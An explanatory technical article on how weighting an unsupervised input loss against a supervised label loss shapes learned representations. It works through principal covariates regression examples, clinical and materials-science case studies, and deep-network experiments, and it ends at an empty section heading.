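# Learning from inputs and learning from labels together: how the balance shapes a learned representation

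## What are the two objectives, and what does training on both mean?

In representation learning, a model learns its own numerical description of each input, whereas older methods relied on features that people chose by hand. The model turns an image, a document or a hospital record into a set of numbers, which it then uses for tasks such as classifying or grouping. Researchers can train the model to capture the structure of the inputs without labels, or to predict a label supplied for each input. Many methods combine the two. Each kind of training retains different information, so the patterns that people later find in the model depend on how much weight each one had.

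Hospital records are a convenient example because they often come with a later outcome. In *Longitudinal patient stratification of electronic health records*, Carr, Javer and colleagues (2021) used records from the Oxford University Hospitals trust. They divided each patient's history into 90-day windows and recorded the diagnoses, procedures and medicines in each window, plus six summary figures for each of 55 laboratory tests. A record could have up to 22 windows and nearly 28,000 entries, most of them blank. For 29,229 patients with diabetes, they also had an outcome, the time from the first diabetes diagnosis to a stroke, a heart attack or another bleeding event.

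Their model compressed each record into 256 numbers, which are the patient's *representation*. The part of the model that computes them is the *encoder*. A *latent factor* is one dimension, topic or cluster of a representation, interpreted as something found in the data, such as a number that rises with kidney trouble or a group of patients whose numbers lie close together. *Capacity* is how much a representation can hold, which depends mainly on its number of dimensions. With too few dimensions, the model has to discard some of the variation or mix several sources of it in one dimension, as Kalinin (2026) explains in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*.

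### Learning from the inputs

Training adjusts a model to lower a *loss*, a number that measures its errors. An *unsupervised objective* is a loss computed from the inputs alone. It has three common forms.

In reconstruction, a second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild the record from the representation. The loss is usually the average squared difference between the original and the copy. The encoder and decoder together are called an autoencoder. If both are linear, the best solution keeps the same directions as principal component analysis (PCA), the classical method that finds where the data vary most. A popular variant hides part of the input. *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues, 2026) hides 75% of the measurements from an intensive-care stay and trains the model to restore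 them.

The second form is data likelihood. A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every possible record, and training raises the probability of the records in the data. Topic models, many clustering models and the variational autoencoder work this way. An ordinary autoencoder's encoder maps each record x to a single position, while a variational autoencoder's encoder outputs a distribution over plausible positions z. The variational autoencoder's loss is −log p(x | z) + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)). The first term falls as the record becomes more probable given its position. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q departs from a fixed reference distribution p, normally a standard bell curve. A larger β reduces how much information z can carry about the record, so capacity here depends on β as well as on the number of dimensions. A probabilistic model whose assumptions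 do not match how the data arose, for example one with too few factors, is a *misspecified model*.

Contrastive matching needs no decoder. The researcher makes two altered copies of the same record, perhaps by deleting different measurements from each, and trains the encoder to place the two copies close together and other patients' records further away. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write the loss as

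−log [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(h, H)/τ) ) ]

where h and h⁺ come from the two copies, the sum runs over the other records H, s measures similarity, and τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. In effect the model picks the true partner out of a line-up. The choice of alterations matters a great deal, because the encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between the copies.

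### Learning from the label

A *supervised objective* is a loss that scores predictions of a given label or outcome. A small extra part of the model, the prediction head, computes the prediction from the representation. For categories, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. For quantities, it is squared error. Carr and colleagues used a different loss because many patients left the records before any event happened. Each time an event occurs, this loss compares that patient's predicted risk with the predicted risks of everyone still under observation.

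If the model only had to describe the Oxford records, it would need to rebuild most of their entries correctly. The 256 numbers would therefore mostly capture whatever accounts for those entries, such as long-term medicines, how often doctors ordered blood tests and which codes the staff favoured. Some of this is medical and some is administrative. Carr and colleagues warn that groups found this way can come from patient drop-out, selective recording or a change of IT system. More generally, Quellec (2026) argues in *Constrained latent state modeling* that reconstruction tends to preserve all observable variation, including noise and recording conditions.

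If the model instead only had to predict the cardiac event, a single risk score per patient would be enough. Carr and colleagues give the example of acute heart failure and sepsis, which can carry very similar short-term risks of death through quite different mechanisms. Training on risk alone does not require a model to distinguish such patients. The model may still do so, since keeping extra information does not raise the label loss, but that loss does not preserve the information either. The extreme result is *class collapse*, in which the representation no longer distinguishes examples that share a label. A related failure, *feature suppression*, occurs when a model never learns a useful feature because an easier one is enough to make the loss low.

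### One loss with two parts

A *joint objective* is a weighted sum of the two losses, trained on one shared representation:

joint loss = (1 − w) × input loss + w × label loss

The *label weight*, w, ranges from 0 to 1, and the *input weight* is 1 − w. At w = 0 the labels have no influence on the encoder, and the model is a plain autoencoder, likelihood model or contrastive model. At w = 1 it is an ordinary predictor. Rathjens and Wiskott (2024), in *Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, use the simplest form of this setup, one encoder that feeds both a decoder and a classifier. They train the decoder and the classifier even at w = 0 and w = 1, where only one of the two losses reaches the encoder. This shows how well a representation learned for one task serves the other. A *linear probe*, which is a linear predictor trained on a frozen representation,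 tests the same thing.

Papers differ in which term of this sum they weight, and a reader who misses the convention will read a result backwards. Rathjens and Wiskott's λ multiplies the reconstruction loss, as does the α in principal covariate regression, a 1992 linear method that Liu, Verbeij and colleagues (2026) extend in *Principal Covariate Regression with Nuclear Norm Penalty*. Others multiply the supervised loss by a *label multiplier*, which has no upper limit, and keep the unsupervised loss at weight 1. *Comparative Analysis of Unsupervised and Supervised Autoencoders for Nuclei Classification* (2025), on kidney-cancer images, describes a search over multipliers from 1 to 10. Dividing the whole loss by 1 + m converts a multiplier m into a label weight of m/(1 + m) without changing where the minimum is. From here on, w always means the label weight.

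| Work | Weight in the paper | Label weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Rathjens and Wiskott | λ on the input loss | 1 − λ |
| Liu and colleagues | α on the input loss | 1 − α |
| *Comparative Analysis of Unsupervised and Supervised Autoencoders for Nuclei Classification* | multiplier m on the label loss, 1 to 10 | m / (1 + m), so 0.50 to 0.91 |
| Carr and colleagues | separate weights, 0.05 on inputs and 1 on outcome | 0.95 |

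(The last two models also contain further loss terms, which the conversion leaves aside.)

Equal weights do not give the two losses equal influence if the losses differ in size. A squared error over thousands of entries and a cross-entropy on one label are in different units, and one can easily be a hundred times the size of the other. Carr and colleagues chose a weight of 0.95 on the outcome to bring the two losses to a similar magnitude, so it does not indicate near-total emphasis on the outcome. Principal covariate regression divides each squared error by the total sum of squares of the thing it predicts, so that each term becomes the fraction of variation left unexplained. Without some such scaling, values of w from different studies are hard to compare.

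### Joint training and staged training

Joint training applies both losses at every step. In staged training, the model learns from the inputs first and from the labels after. Krähenmann and colleagues train in stages because labels are scarce in intensive care. Each endpoint needs its own labels, diagnoses require expert review, and the median machine-learning study in the field covers around 488 patients, while their largest dataset has 92,001 stays. After 400 passes through the unlabelled stays, they either fit a linear probe on the labels, which leaves the encoder unchanged, or finetune the encoder and head together on the label loss. Finetuning doesn't use the input loss, so the first stage affects the finetuned model only through its starting weights.

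Staged training can be written as a joint loss whose weights switch partway through, with w equal to 0 in the first stage and 1 in the second. *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification* (2025) writes it this way for a method whose autoencoder compresses the regression target rather than the input, but the same formulation works for inputs. Some schedules combine staged and joint training. Carr and colleagues trained on reconstruction alone with 493,470 patients, then switched to the joint loss for the diabetes patients only.

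*Stacked What-Where Auto-encoders* (2015) argues that an autoencoder can settle on a trivial solution, and that joint training with a label loss from the start steers it towards meaningful factors. This assumes that the labels mark the distinctions a researcher wants, which is more likely for object categories in photographs than for a single clinical event.

### What "discovered" means

Training produces only numbers. A person then identifies groups, dimensions or features in them and names them, though researchers often write that the model discovered a subtype or a factor. Even when an outcome guides the grouping, the training data don't include the group each patient belongs to. For this reason, the review *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (2026) counts the clustering step as unsupervised in both "outcome-informed" and "outcome-agnostic" methods.

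The structure found in a dataset depends on the training objective and on the methods applied afterwards. Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas (2026), in *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures*, analysed behaviour questionnaires for 770 preschool children in Cyprus. An autoencoder followed by one clustering method found no groups and assigned every child to noise. PCA followed by another method gave four groups, with names ranging from "High Adaptive Functioning" to "High Behavioral Risk". They then trained a contrastive model to match each child's questionnaire with the teacher's own, instead of matching two altered copies of the same input. This model placed the correct child among the ten nearest candidates 56% of the time, compared with 2% for PCA, but it separated the four groups less clearly. Adding a loss for predicting behaviour partly restored the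 groups but made the matching worse. The comparison of groups favoured PCA, because the groups had been defined using PCA.

The same data can also contain several real groupings. In *Outcome-Guided Disease Subtyping for High-Dimensional Omics Data*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2020) analyzed gene-activity data from patients with lung disease. They found clean clusters by sex with one set of 50 genes and clean clusters by age with another. When guided by a breathing test, their method found three clusters related to neither sex nor age. They chose the first two gene sets for their link to sex and age, so the example shows that these groupings exist but not which of them an unguided method would find. Quellec also notes that separate training runs with the same objective can reach equally good losses with quite different latent factors.

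### When the largest differences are not the useful ones

The two objectives conflict mostly when the main differences between records are not the ones that predict the outcome. Carr and colleagues simulated 60,000 patients with this mismatch. Some groups differed strongly in their records but not in risk, as might happen when hospitals follow different local guidance. Others differed less in their records, but in ways tied to risk. The table shows how closely the groups the model found match the true ones, on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

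| Training | Groups in the records, unrelated to risk | Groups by risk | Groups by record and risk together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only (w = 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Outcome only (w = 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Both (w = 0.95) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The mixture missed the groups unrelated to risk as completely as the pure predictor did. Its gain was in separating patients who reach a similar risk by different routes. Carr and colleagues built this pattern into the simulation, so it shows that the conflict can arise, but not how often it does in real records. Among the diabetes patients, groups from the inputs and groups from the outcome agreed little (at most 0.13). No one knows the true groups there, and Carr and colleagues say it is unclear how to set the weights without them.

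Bair and Tibshirani (2004) found a similar result in real tumours. Their paper, *Semi-Supervised Methods to Predict Patient Survival from Gene Expression Data*, used 7,399 gene measurements from 240 lymphoma patients. When they split the patients into two clusters using all the genes, survival did not differ significantly between the clusters (p = 0.416). They then ranked the genes by their link to survival in 160 of the patients and clustered the other 80 on the top 25 genes. Survival now differed significantly (p = 0.0001). Using the outcome alone worked less well. A classifier trained only to separate long from short survivors reached p = 0.03 on the 80 held-out patients, against 0.008 for one trained on clusters of outcome-selected genes. They attribute this to overlapping survival times. If patients with one type of tumour live only slightly longer than those with another, dividing patients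 by survival time puts many in the wrong group.

Kalinin's analysis of the variational autoencoder shows why training on inputs alone ignores small differences. Suppose two equally common kinds of record are at +a and −a, and the representation has one dimension. The best model keeps the two kinds apart only if a² is greater than βσ², where σ² is the noise variance that the model assumes in the inputs. Otherwise, it gives both kinds the same representation. This condition depends on the size of the difference but not on what it predicts, so the model loses a faint sign of a coming heart attack as readily as an equally faint quirk of coding. Adding a label loss lets the model keep smaller differences if they predict the outcome. For linear models, algebra gives the exact effect of every value of w.

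## What does the loss weight do when the answer can be worked out exactly?

Principal covariates regression combines PCA and linear regression in one objective, and a short calculation gives its best representation for any label weight. De Jong and Kiers designed the method to predict from many correlated inputs, where ordinary regression is unreliable. Kiers explains in *Some Alternatives to PLS* (2003) that when there are at least as many inputs as records, some weighted sum of the inputs will almost certainly fit the training labels perfectly, even if it fails on new records. One remedy is to compress the inputs with PCA and run the regression on a few components. But PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can discard information that the prediction needs. De Jong and Kiers instead chose the components to both summarize the inputs and predict the labels.

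### The loss and its solution

Let X be a table with one row per record and one column per input, and Y a table with one row per record and one column per label. Every column has mean zero. The model computes r latent factors for each record as weighted sums of its inputs, which gives a third table, T = XW. It then rebuilds the inputs as TA and predicts the labels as TB. W acts as the encoder, A as the decoder and B as the prediction head. The loss is

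(1 − w) ‖X − TA‖² + w ‖Y − TB‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries.

The first step is to eliminate A and B. Rescaling or mixing the columns of T makes no difference to the loss, because A and B can undo it, so the columns can have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. Least squares then gives A = TᵀX and B = TᵀY, and the loss becomes

(1 − w) (‖X‖² − ‖TᵀX‖²) + w (‖Y‖² − ‖TᵀY‖²)

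Because the data fix ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖², minimising the loss means maximising (1 − w) ‖TᵀX‖² + w ‖TᵀY‖², the weighted variation that the factors explain.

Next, let Ŷ be the predictions from an ordinary regression of the labels on all the inputs. The part of Y that this regression misses is uncorrelated with every input, so it is also uncorrelated with every factor, since the factors are sums of inputs. This means that TᵀY equals TᵀŶ, and Ŷ can replace Y. The quantity to maximise is now the sum of the diagonal entries of TᵀMT, where

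M = (1 − w) XXᵀ + w ŶŶᵀ

The mixed matrix M has one row and one column per record. An entry of XXᵀ is large and positive when two records depart from the average in similar ways, and an entry of ŶŶᵀ is large and positive when the regression predicts similar departures in their labels. M is therefore a table of similarities between records, and w sets how much similarity in the inputs counts relative to similarity in the predicted labels.

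An eigenvector of M is a column of numbers v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. By a standard result in linear algebra, the best T consists of the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the weighted variation that its factor explains. The calculation finds the best solution directly, so the result doesn't depend on starting values or on when training stops, as it does in a deep network. When there are fewer inputs than records, an equivalent matrix with one row per input gives the same factors with less computation.

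At w = 0, M is XXᵀ and the factors are those of PCA. At w = 1, M is ŶŶᵀ and the factors summarise only the regression's predictions. If there are at least as many factors as labels, the model then makes the same predictions as ordinary regression. With fewer factors, it becomes reduced-rank regression, which finds the best predictions possible with r factors.

At w = 1, the factors come from ŶŶᵀ alone, which has no more nonzero eigenvalues than there are labels, so one label leaves nothing for a second factor. *Improving Sample and Feature Selection with Principal Covariates Regression* (Cersonsky, Helfrecht and colleagues, 2020) shows a case in which the second factor is zero. Any input weight above zero fills that factor with the largest variation left in the inputs, so the representation can change abruptly as w drops below 1.

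### One factor, two inputs: a jump

The effect of w between the endpoints is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ with variance 4 and x₂ with variance 1, and the label is equal to x₂. The model may keep only one factor. If it keeps x₁, it loses x₂ and with it the label. If it keeps x₂, it predicts the label perfectly and loses x₁. The errors per record are:

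| Factor kept | Input error | Label error | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 4 | 0 | 4(1 − w) |

The joint losses for x₁ and x₂ are equal at w = 0.75. Below that weight, the best factor is x₁ and the label has no effect on the representation. Above it, the best factor is x₂.

A blend of x₁ and x₂ never has a lower joint loss than the better of the two alone, even for weights near 0.75. If x₂ supplies a share s of the factor's variance and x₁ the rest, the joint loss is 1 + s(3 − 4w). This is a straight line in s, so its lowest point is at s = 0 or s = 1, except at w = 0.75, where the line is flat and every blend does equally well.

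The switching point depends on the units of the inputs and the label. Dividing each loss by the total variance of what it predicts (5 for the inputs, 1 for the label) moves the switch from 0.75 to 0.375. If the inputs have variances a and b, with a larger than b, and the label has variance c and is a multiple of the lower-variance input, the switch with raw losses is at w = (a − b)/(a − b + c). Halving the label's scale cuts c to a quarter and moves the switch from 0.75 to 0.92. Kiers points out that rescaling the data has the same effect as choosing another weight.

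With two factors, the model keeps both inputs, so both errors are zero and every w below 1 gives the same result. The weight mattered only because the representation was too small to keep both. The same question of capacity arises in deep networks, though it is less clear-cut there.

### One factor, two inputs: a rotation

Now keep the same inputs but change the label. Divide each input by its standard deviation to get z₁ and z₂, and let the label be 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂. It now depends on both inputs. Draw z₁ as the horizontal axis and z₂ as the vertical one, so that every possible factor is a direction in the plane. PCA's factor lies at 0 degrees, along x₁, and the label lies at 53 degrees. On raw losses the angle θ of the best factor satisfies

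tan 2θ = 0.96w / (3 − 3.28w)

| Label weight w | Angle from x₁ | Input variation left unexplained | Label variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 20% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 10° | 22% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 32° | 37% | 13% |
| 1 | 53° | 58% | 0% |

The factor turns gradually as w increases. Moving from w = 0 to w = 0.5 reduces the input variation it captures by only 2 percentage points and increases the label variation it captures by 17 points. Dividing each loss by its total variance makes the factor turn faster, reaching 36 degrees at w = 0.5 instead of 10.

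The difference between the two examples comes from the mixed matrix. Along the directions z₁ and z₂, and per record, it is

| | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 4(1 − w) + 0.36w | 0.48w |
| z₂ | 0.48w | (1 − w) + 0.64w |

The label is correlated with both inputs, which produces the entry 0.48w. This entry couples the two directions, so the eigenvectors turn as w grows. When the label was equal to x₂, the entry was zero for every w. The input and label parts of the matrix then had the same eigenvectors, x₁ and x₂, so the weight could change only which of them had the larger eigenvalue.

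The same result follows from how the errors change when the factor turns away from x₁ by a small angle. The input error rises with the square of the angle, so it barely changes at first. If the label is correlated with x₁, the label error falls in proportion to the angle, so a small turn always lowers the total loss. If the label is uncorrelated with x₁, the label error also changes only with the square of the angle, and a small turn lowers the total loss only when w is already large enough for a complete turn to lower it.

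Real labels are rarely exactly uncorrelated with the main component of the inputs, so exact jumps should be rare, but near-jumps can still happen. If the label is 0.1z₁ + 0.995z₂, the factor is 17 degrees from z₁ when w = 0.7 and 70 degrees from it when w = 0.8, so 53 of its 84 degrees of rotation happen between those two weights. A researcher who tried only weights of 0.5 and 0.9 would see two factors that look unrelated, with no sign that one turns gradually into the other.

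The jump also results from adding the two losses. Kiers proposes maximising the product of two fractions, the share of input variation explained and the share of label variation explained. A high value of one fraction can make up for a very low value of the other in a sum, but not in a product, which is near zero whenever either fraction is. In the jump example, the product is largest for a blend that explains 40% of the input variation and 67% of the label variation, and no weighted sum singles out this blend. The product has no weight to tune and doesn't depend on units, but it gives the researcher less control over the balance.

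### Kernels and classes

The inputs enter M only through XXᵀ, the table of similarities between records, so any other suitable measure of similarity can take its place. This is the basis of the kernel version that Helfrecht, Cersonsky and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression*, derive. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two records, for example exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If K is the table of kernel scores, the mixed matrix becomes

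M = (1 − w) K + w ŶŶᵀ, with Ŷ = K(K + λI)⁻¹Y

where λ is a penalty that discourages overfitting. The factors are again the top eigenvectors. They can now be curved functions of the original inputs, although finding them still takes only linear algebra.

Class labels need a different adjustment because the numbers assigned to classes are arbitrary, which makes squared error on them meaningless. In *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025) first train a linear classifier on all the inputs, then use its confidence scores in place of Ŷ. They tried this on molecules from a public toxicity dataset, labeled by a test for interference with a nerve enzyme. On the PCA map (w = 0), toxic and non-toxic molecules were mixed, and a classifier using the map called every molecule non-toxic. As they raised the label weight, the boundary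 became clearer, and predictions from the map eventually beat those of a classifier that used all the inputs.

For two classes they recommend a high label weight below 1, such as 0.95. The map's first direction then reproduces the classifier's decision almost completely, and the input loss makes the second show differences between molecules that are unrelated to toxicity. At w = 1 the second direction would be missing, so molecules with the same score but quite different structures would appear at the same point.

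### What happens on real materials

Helfrecht and colleagues tried a range of weights on CSD-1000r, a dataset of the atoms in 1,000 organic crystals. For each atom, the inputs describe the arrangement of its neighbours, and the label is its chemical shielding, a quantity that determines the atom's signal in nuclear magnetic resonance. They used 25,600 atoms, trained on half and measured the errors on the other half. The representation had two factors, so they could draw it as a map.

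At w = 0 the map separated the atoms cleanly by element, since that is the largest difference in the inputs, but a linear model predicting shielding from map position left 93% of the variation unexplained. At w = 1 the prediction was as good as full linear regression (11% unexplained), but the first factor was just the regression score, the second carried nothing meaningful, and the map no longer showed the structure of the data. At w = 0.5 the label error was still 11%, and the input error was 58%, compared with 46% for PCA and 96% at w = 1. The elements still formed recognisable clusters, and oxygen, whose shieldings vary most, stretched into a diagonal band along which the shielding changed. The kernel version at the same weight cut the label error to under 3%.

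The middle weight did so well here partly because predicting one label takes only one direction, which left the other factor free to describe the inputs. The table gives the held-out linear results for this dataset and three others. Each cell lists the errors for w = 1, the best middle weight, and w = 0. An error is roughly the fraction of variation left unexplained.

| Data | Factors | Labels | Best w | Label error | Input error |
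|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSD-1000r | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.58 / 0.46 |
| Carbon structures | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.44 / 0.24 |
| Small molecules (QM9) | 2 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.56 / 0.54 |
| Small molecules (QM9) | 12 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.33 |
| Azaphenacene crystals | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.55 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.51 / 0.37 |

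For the small molecules, two factors can't represent all twelve properties, and the compromise adds 0.07 to the label error, compared with 0.01 for twelve factors. In the twelve-factor model, the input error also dropped abruptly near w = 1, as soon as the input weight rose above zero. Helfrecht and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the twelve properties are nearly copies of each other, and several are closely related energies. Regression on the properties therefore made little use of some of the twelve factors. In the azaphenacene data, which has only 311 crystals, one of the two labels was almost impossible to predict at any weight.

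The kernel PCA map sorted the carbon structures into wires, sheets and three-dimensional crystals. When each structure's energy was the label, the mixed map kept these groups and also ordered the structures by how far their bond angles were from ideal, which matters for stability.

However, a label won't bring out a pattern unrelated to it. In *The rule of four*, Gazzarrini, Cersonsky and colleagues (2023) investigated why about 60% of the compounds in a large materials database have a repeating unit whose number of atoms is a multiple of four. They built a map with formation energy as the label. The first factor followed the energy, but neither it nor the later factors separated the multiples of four from the rest. This suggested that these compounds aren't more stable than chemically similar ones. A more flexible classifier, trained directly on whether the count was a multiple of four,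 reached 87% accuracy using a simpler description of the atoms' surroundings. The pattern was in the data, but it accounted for too little variation to show up in the leading factors and was too weakly related to energy for the label to help.

### Why the best weight is so often near one half

Helfrecht and colleagues suggest that researchers with no specific reason to favour one task should pick the weight that minimises the plain sum of the input error and the label error. The best weights in the table are all near 0.5, and Cersonsky and colleagues report the same for most models of this kind. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic rather than from the materials. The sum of the two errors is exactly twice the joint loss at w = 0.5, and the model trained at w = 0.5 minimises that loss, so no other weight can give a smaller sum on the training data.

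Only held-out data can give a different answer. On held-out data, the best label weights for the linear and kernel models ranged from 0.35 to 0.6, with the lowest values on the small azaphenacene dataset. The sum also often barely changes with the weight, so the exact choice of weight matters little. In the jump example, every weight below 0.75 gives the same factor and therefore the same sum.

An even split is therefore best by a standard that counts one per cent of input variation the same as one per cent of label variation. A researcher who cares more about prediction than about representing the inputs faithfully, or the reverse, has no reason to use that standard.

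### Choosing the number of factors at the same time

The number of factors mattered as much as the weight in these examples, and the researcher has to choose it in the original method. The 2026 version from Liu and colleagues selects it during the fit. They place the weighted labels and the weighted inputs side by side in one table, regress that table on the inputs, and break the result into components. Each component has a strength, called a singular value, which is the square root of an eigenvalue of the mixed matrix. The method subtracts a fixed penalty from every strength and drops any component whose strength falls to zero or below. They tune the penalty, which sets the number of factors, on held-out prediction error. The label weight still sets the directions of the factors.

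The simulated inputs contained ten real factors, only four of which predicted the outcomes. With a single outcome and little noise, the method kept about four factors. With several outcomes or more noise, the number rose towards ten. The input loss rewards a factor for explaining the inputs whether or not it predicts the outcomes, so the method also keeps non-predictive factors when the predictive signal is hard to detect.

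Liu and colleagues estimated the best label weights by maximum likelihood, and on real data the weights were very small. In a study of 240 adults, with 36 questionnaire items on coping habits as inputs and depression a year later as the outcome, the label weight was 0.03. A model fitted to all the data had four factors, and the one most strongly tied to depression combined catastrophising with blaming others. The method predicted depression about as well as ridge regression, which penalises large weights and finds no factors. On brain scans from 985 people, with 4,950 measures of connection between brain regions and seven outcomes, the label weight was 0.003. Liu and colleagues describe that model, which kept over 100 factors, as essentially PCA. When they modelled each outcome separately, the method explained 15% of the variation in age among held-out people, compared with 22% for ridge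 regression.

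## Do the two objectives help or hinder each other in deep networks?

As in the linear case, adding the input loss to a deep network can't improve the fit to the training labels if training finds the best possible weights. Reconstruction can therefore help a classifier only by improving its predictions on new data or by helping training reach a better solution than labels alone would. Some researchers have reported these benefits, while others have found that the two objectives compete for capacity in the representation.

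### Reconstruction as a regulariser

A regulariser is anything added to training that discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, most commonly a penalty on large weights. In *Supervised autoencoders*, Le, Patterson and White (2018) proposed using reconstruction error as a regulariser. Their model is an ordinary classifier whose hidden layer also feeds a decoder. Others had already used such models to learn from unlabelled data, but Le and colleagues asked whether the decoder helps when every example has a label. They argued that many encoders predict the training labels equally well, but some rely on accidental patterns. An encoder that must also preserve the structure of the inputs is less likely to rely on them.

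For linear encoders, they proved a theorem about *uniform stability*. A training method is uniformly stable if replacing any one of its t training examples changes the loss on a new example by at most a small amount that shrinks towards zero as t grows. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff showed in 2002 that such a method has a small gap between its error on the training data and on new data.

The proof bounds how much the label loss can change when one of the t training examples is replaced. Each example contributes only 1/t of the average loss, so replacing one shifts the loss slightly. Because squared reconstruction error curves upwards, this slight shift can move the best reconstructions only a short way. Le and colleagues then assume that any change to the encoder that alters the label predictions also alters the reconstructions by a comparable amount, so the label predictions barely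 move either. The resulting bound is roughly proportional to n/(ct), where c measures how sharply the reconstruction loss curves and n is the number of training examples needed to express all the others as weighted sums.

The bound for a penalty on large weights shrinks at the same rate, so the theorem doesn't show that reconstruction is the better regulariser. Le and colleagues argue that reconstruction distorts the predictions less, since it doesn't pull every weight towards zero. The bound is also too loose to help when examples are scarce. If the inputs vary in d independent directions, n must be at least about d, and t must be much larger than that before the bound becomes small. The central assumption fails if the prediction head relies on a dimension that the decoder ignores. The theorem also holds the head and the decoder fixed while the encoder changes, whereas real training adjusts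 all three.

The experiments went beyond what the theorem covers. Le and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture with and without the reconstruction loss. The vowel data contain 990 recordings of 11 English vowels, SUSY contains five million simulated particle collisions, and MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits. Each cell gives test accuracy in per cent, without and then with reconstruction, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

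| Type of network, one hidden layer | Vowels | SUSY | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52.5 → 55.0 | 76.4 → 76.5 | 91.2 → 92.2 |
| Sigmoid units | 87.0 → 90.7 | 76.9 → 77.8 | 92.5 → 94.5 |
| ReLU units | 72.3 → 85.5 | 65.3 → 72.0 | 97.3 → 98.0 |
| Linear, on kernel similarities | 74.9 → 92.5 | 77.4 → 77.3 | 95.5 → 96.7 |

The largest gains came on the smallest dataset, as one would expect from a regulariser, but less overfitting explains only part of them. On the vowels, the kernel network's training accuracy also rose, from 82.4% to 93.2%, which accounts for more than half of its 17.7-point gain in test accuracy. The rest came from a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, which is what the theorem is about. That gap fell from 7.5 points to 0.6. Either training found a better solution, or the plain network had needed heavier penalties of other kinds, which Le and colleagues chose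 separately for each model.

They write that reconstruction never harms performance, but their results on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, include an exception. They increased the hidden layer from 20 units to 10,000. With ReLU units, the supervised autoencoder did worse than the plain network when the layer was small, caught up when the layer had about half as many units as the input, and ended about two points ahead. A plain network can separate ten classes with around ten units, so a small layer does little harm to its performance, but the supervised autoencoder also has to store a description of the image in the same units.

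In a deeper network trained on the same photographs, a label multiplier of 0.01 (a label weight of 0.01) gave better test accuracy than multipliers of 0.1 and 1 (label weights of 0.09 and 0.50). Multipliers below 0.01 gave worse accuracy. Training the autoencoder first and the classifier afterwards reached only about 40% test accuracy.

### Reconstructing the target instead

Le and colleagues' central assumption is plausible because a class label is much simpler than an image. In other tasks the target is larger than the input, such as when tagging every object in a photograph or forecasting many clinical measurements over time. A representation that describes the input well may then do little to help predict the target. For such tasks, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) reconstruct the target in *Target-Embedding Autoencoders for Supervised Representation Learning*.

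Their encoder compresses the target y into a representation z, and a decoder rebuilds y from it. A separate predictor learns to produce a suitable z from the input x, and the same decoder turns this into a prediction. The loss is

ℓ(decoder(predictor(x)), y) + ℓ(decoder(encoder(y)), y)

The encoder needs y, which is unknown for new cases, so it is discarded after training. The representation must therefore contain the information needed to produce the target, in a form that can be predicted from the input. The linear version has a proven stability bound that is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

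This loss doesn't fill the representation with input details that are irrelevant to the target, so it avoids one source of competition between the objectives. But it also doesn't train the model to learn anything else about the inputs. Jarrett and van der Schaar expect no benefit when the target has few dimensions, because there is little to compress.

### Competition for room in the representation

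Rathjens and Wiskott tested whether classifying an image and reconstructing it help each other in deep predictive coding networks, as designers of these networks had often assumed. The networks are inspired by a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. An earlier study of one such network, PredNet, had found, however, that adding a classifier made its predicted video frames worse.

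To see whether the problem was more general, they used the simple model described earlier, with one encoder for both tasks. They tried 12 label weights from 0 to 1, with extra values close to both ends. They used three kinds of network: fully connected networks; convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image; and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. They trained all three on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and also trained the convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10. With at least five runs per setting, they trained about 10,000 models in total.

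Accuracy was highest at a label weight of w = 1, and reconstruction was best at w = 0. As w decreased from 1 to 0, reconstruction error generally fell at a fairly even rate, while accuracy stayed high until w was close to 0 and then dropped sharply. Setting w = 0.1 therefore gave tolerable results on both tasks, though not the best on either.

The figure is so low partly because the two losses differ in size. The finished models had reconstruction errors of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, whereas a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. Even with a weight of 0.1 on the classification loss, failing to classify would add more to the total loss (0.23) than reconstructing badly (0.09).

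Rathjens and Wiskott also trained networks with a three-dimensional representation so they could plot it. At w = 1 each class formed a nearly straight ray from a shared centre. Moving an image further out along its class's ray makes the classifier more confident. This arrangement is close to class collapse, since images of one class differ in little besides their distance along the ray. At w = 0.8 the rays remained but the points scattered around them. At w = 0 the classes formed partly overlapping clouds instead.

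The reconstructions changed in the same way. At w = 1 the decoder produced nearly the same image for every member of a class. It received little information beyond the class, and the output with the lowest squared error is then the class average. At w = 0.8 some individual details came back, and at w = 0 most of them did.

### How much capacity removes the conflict

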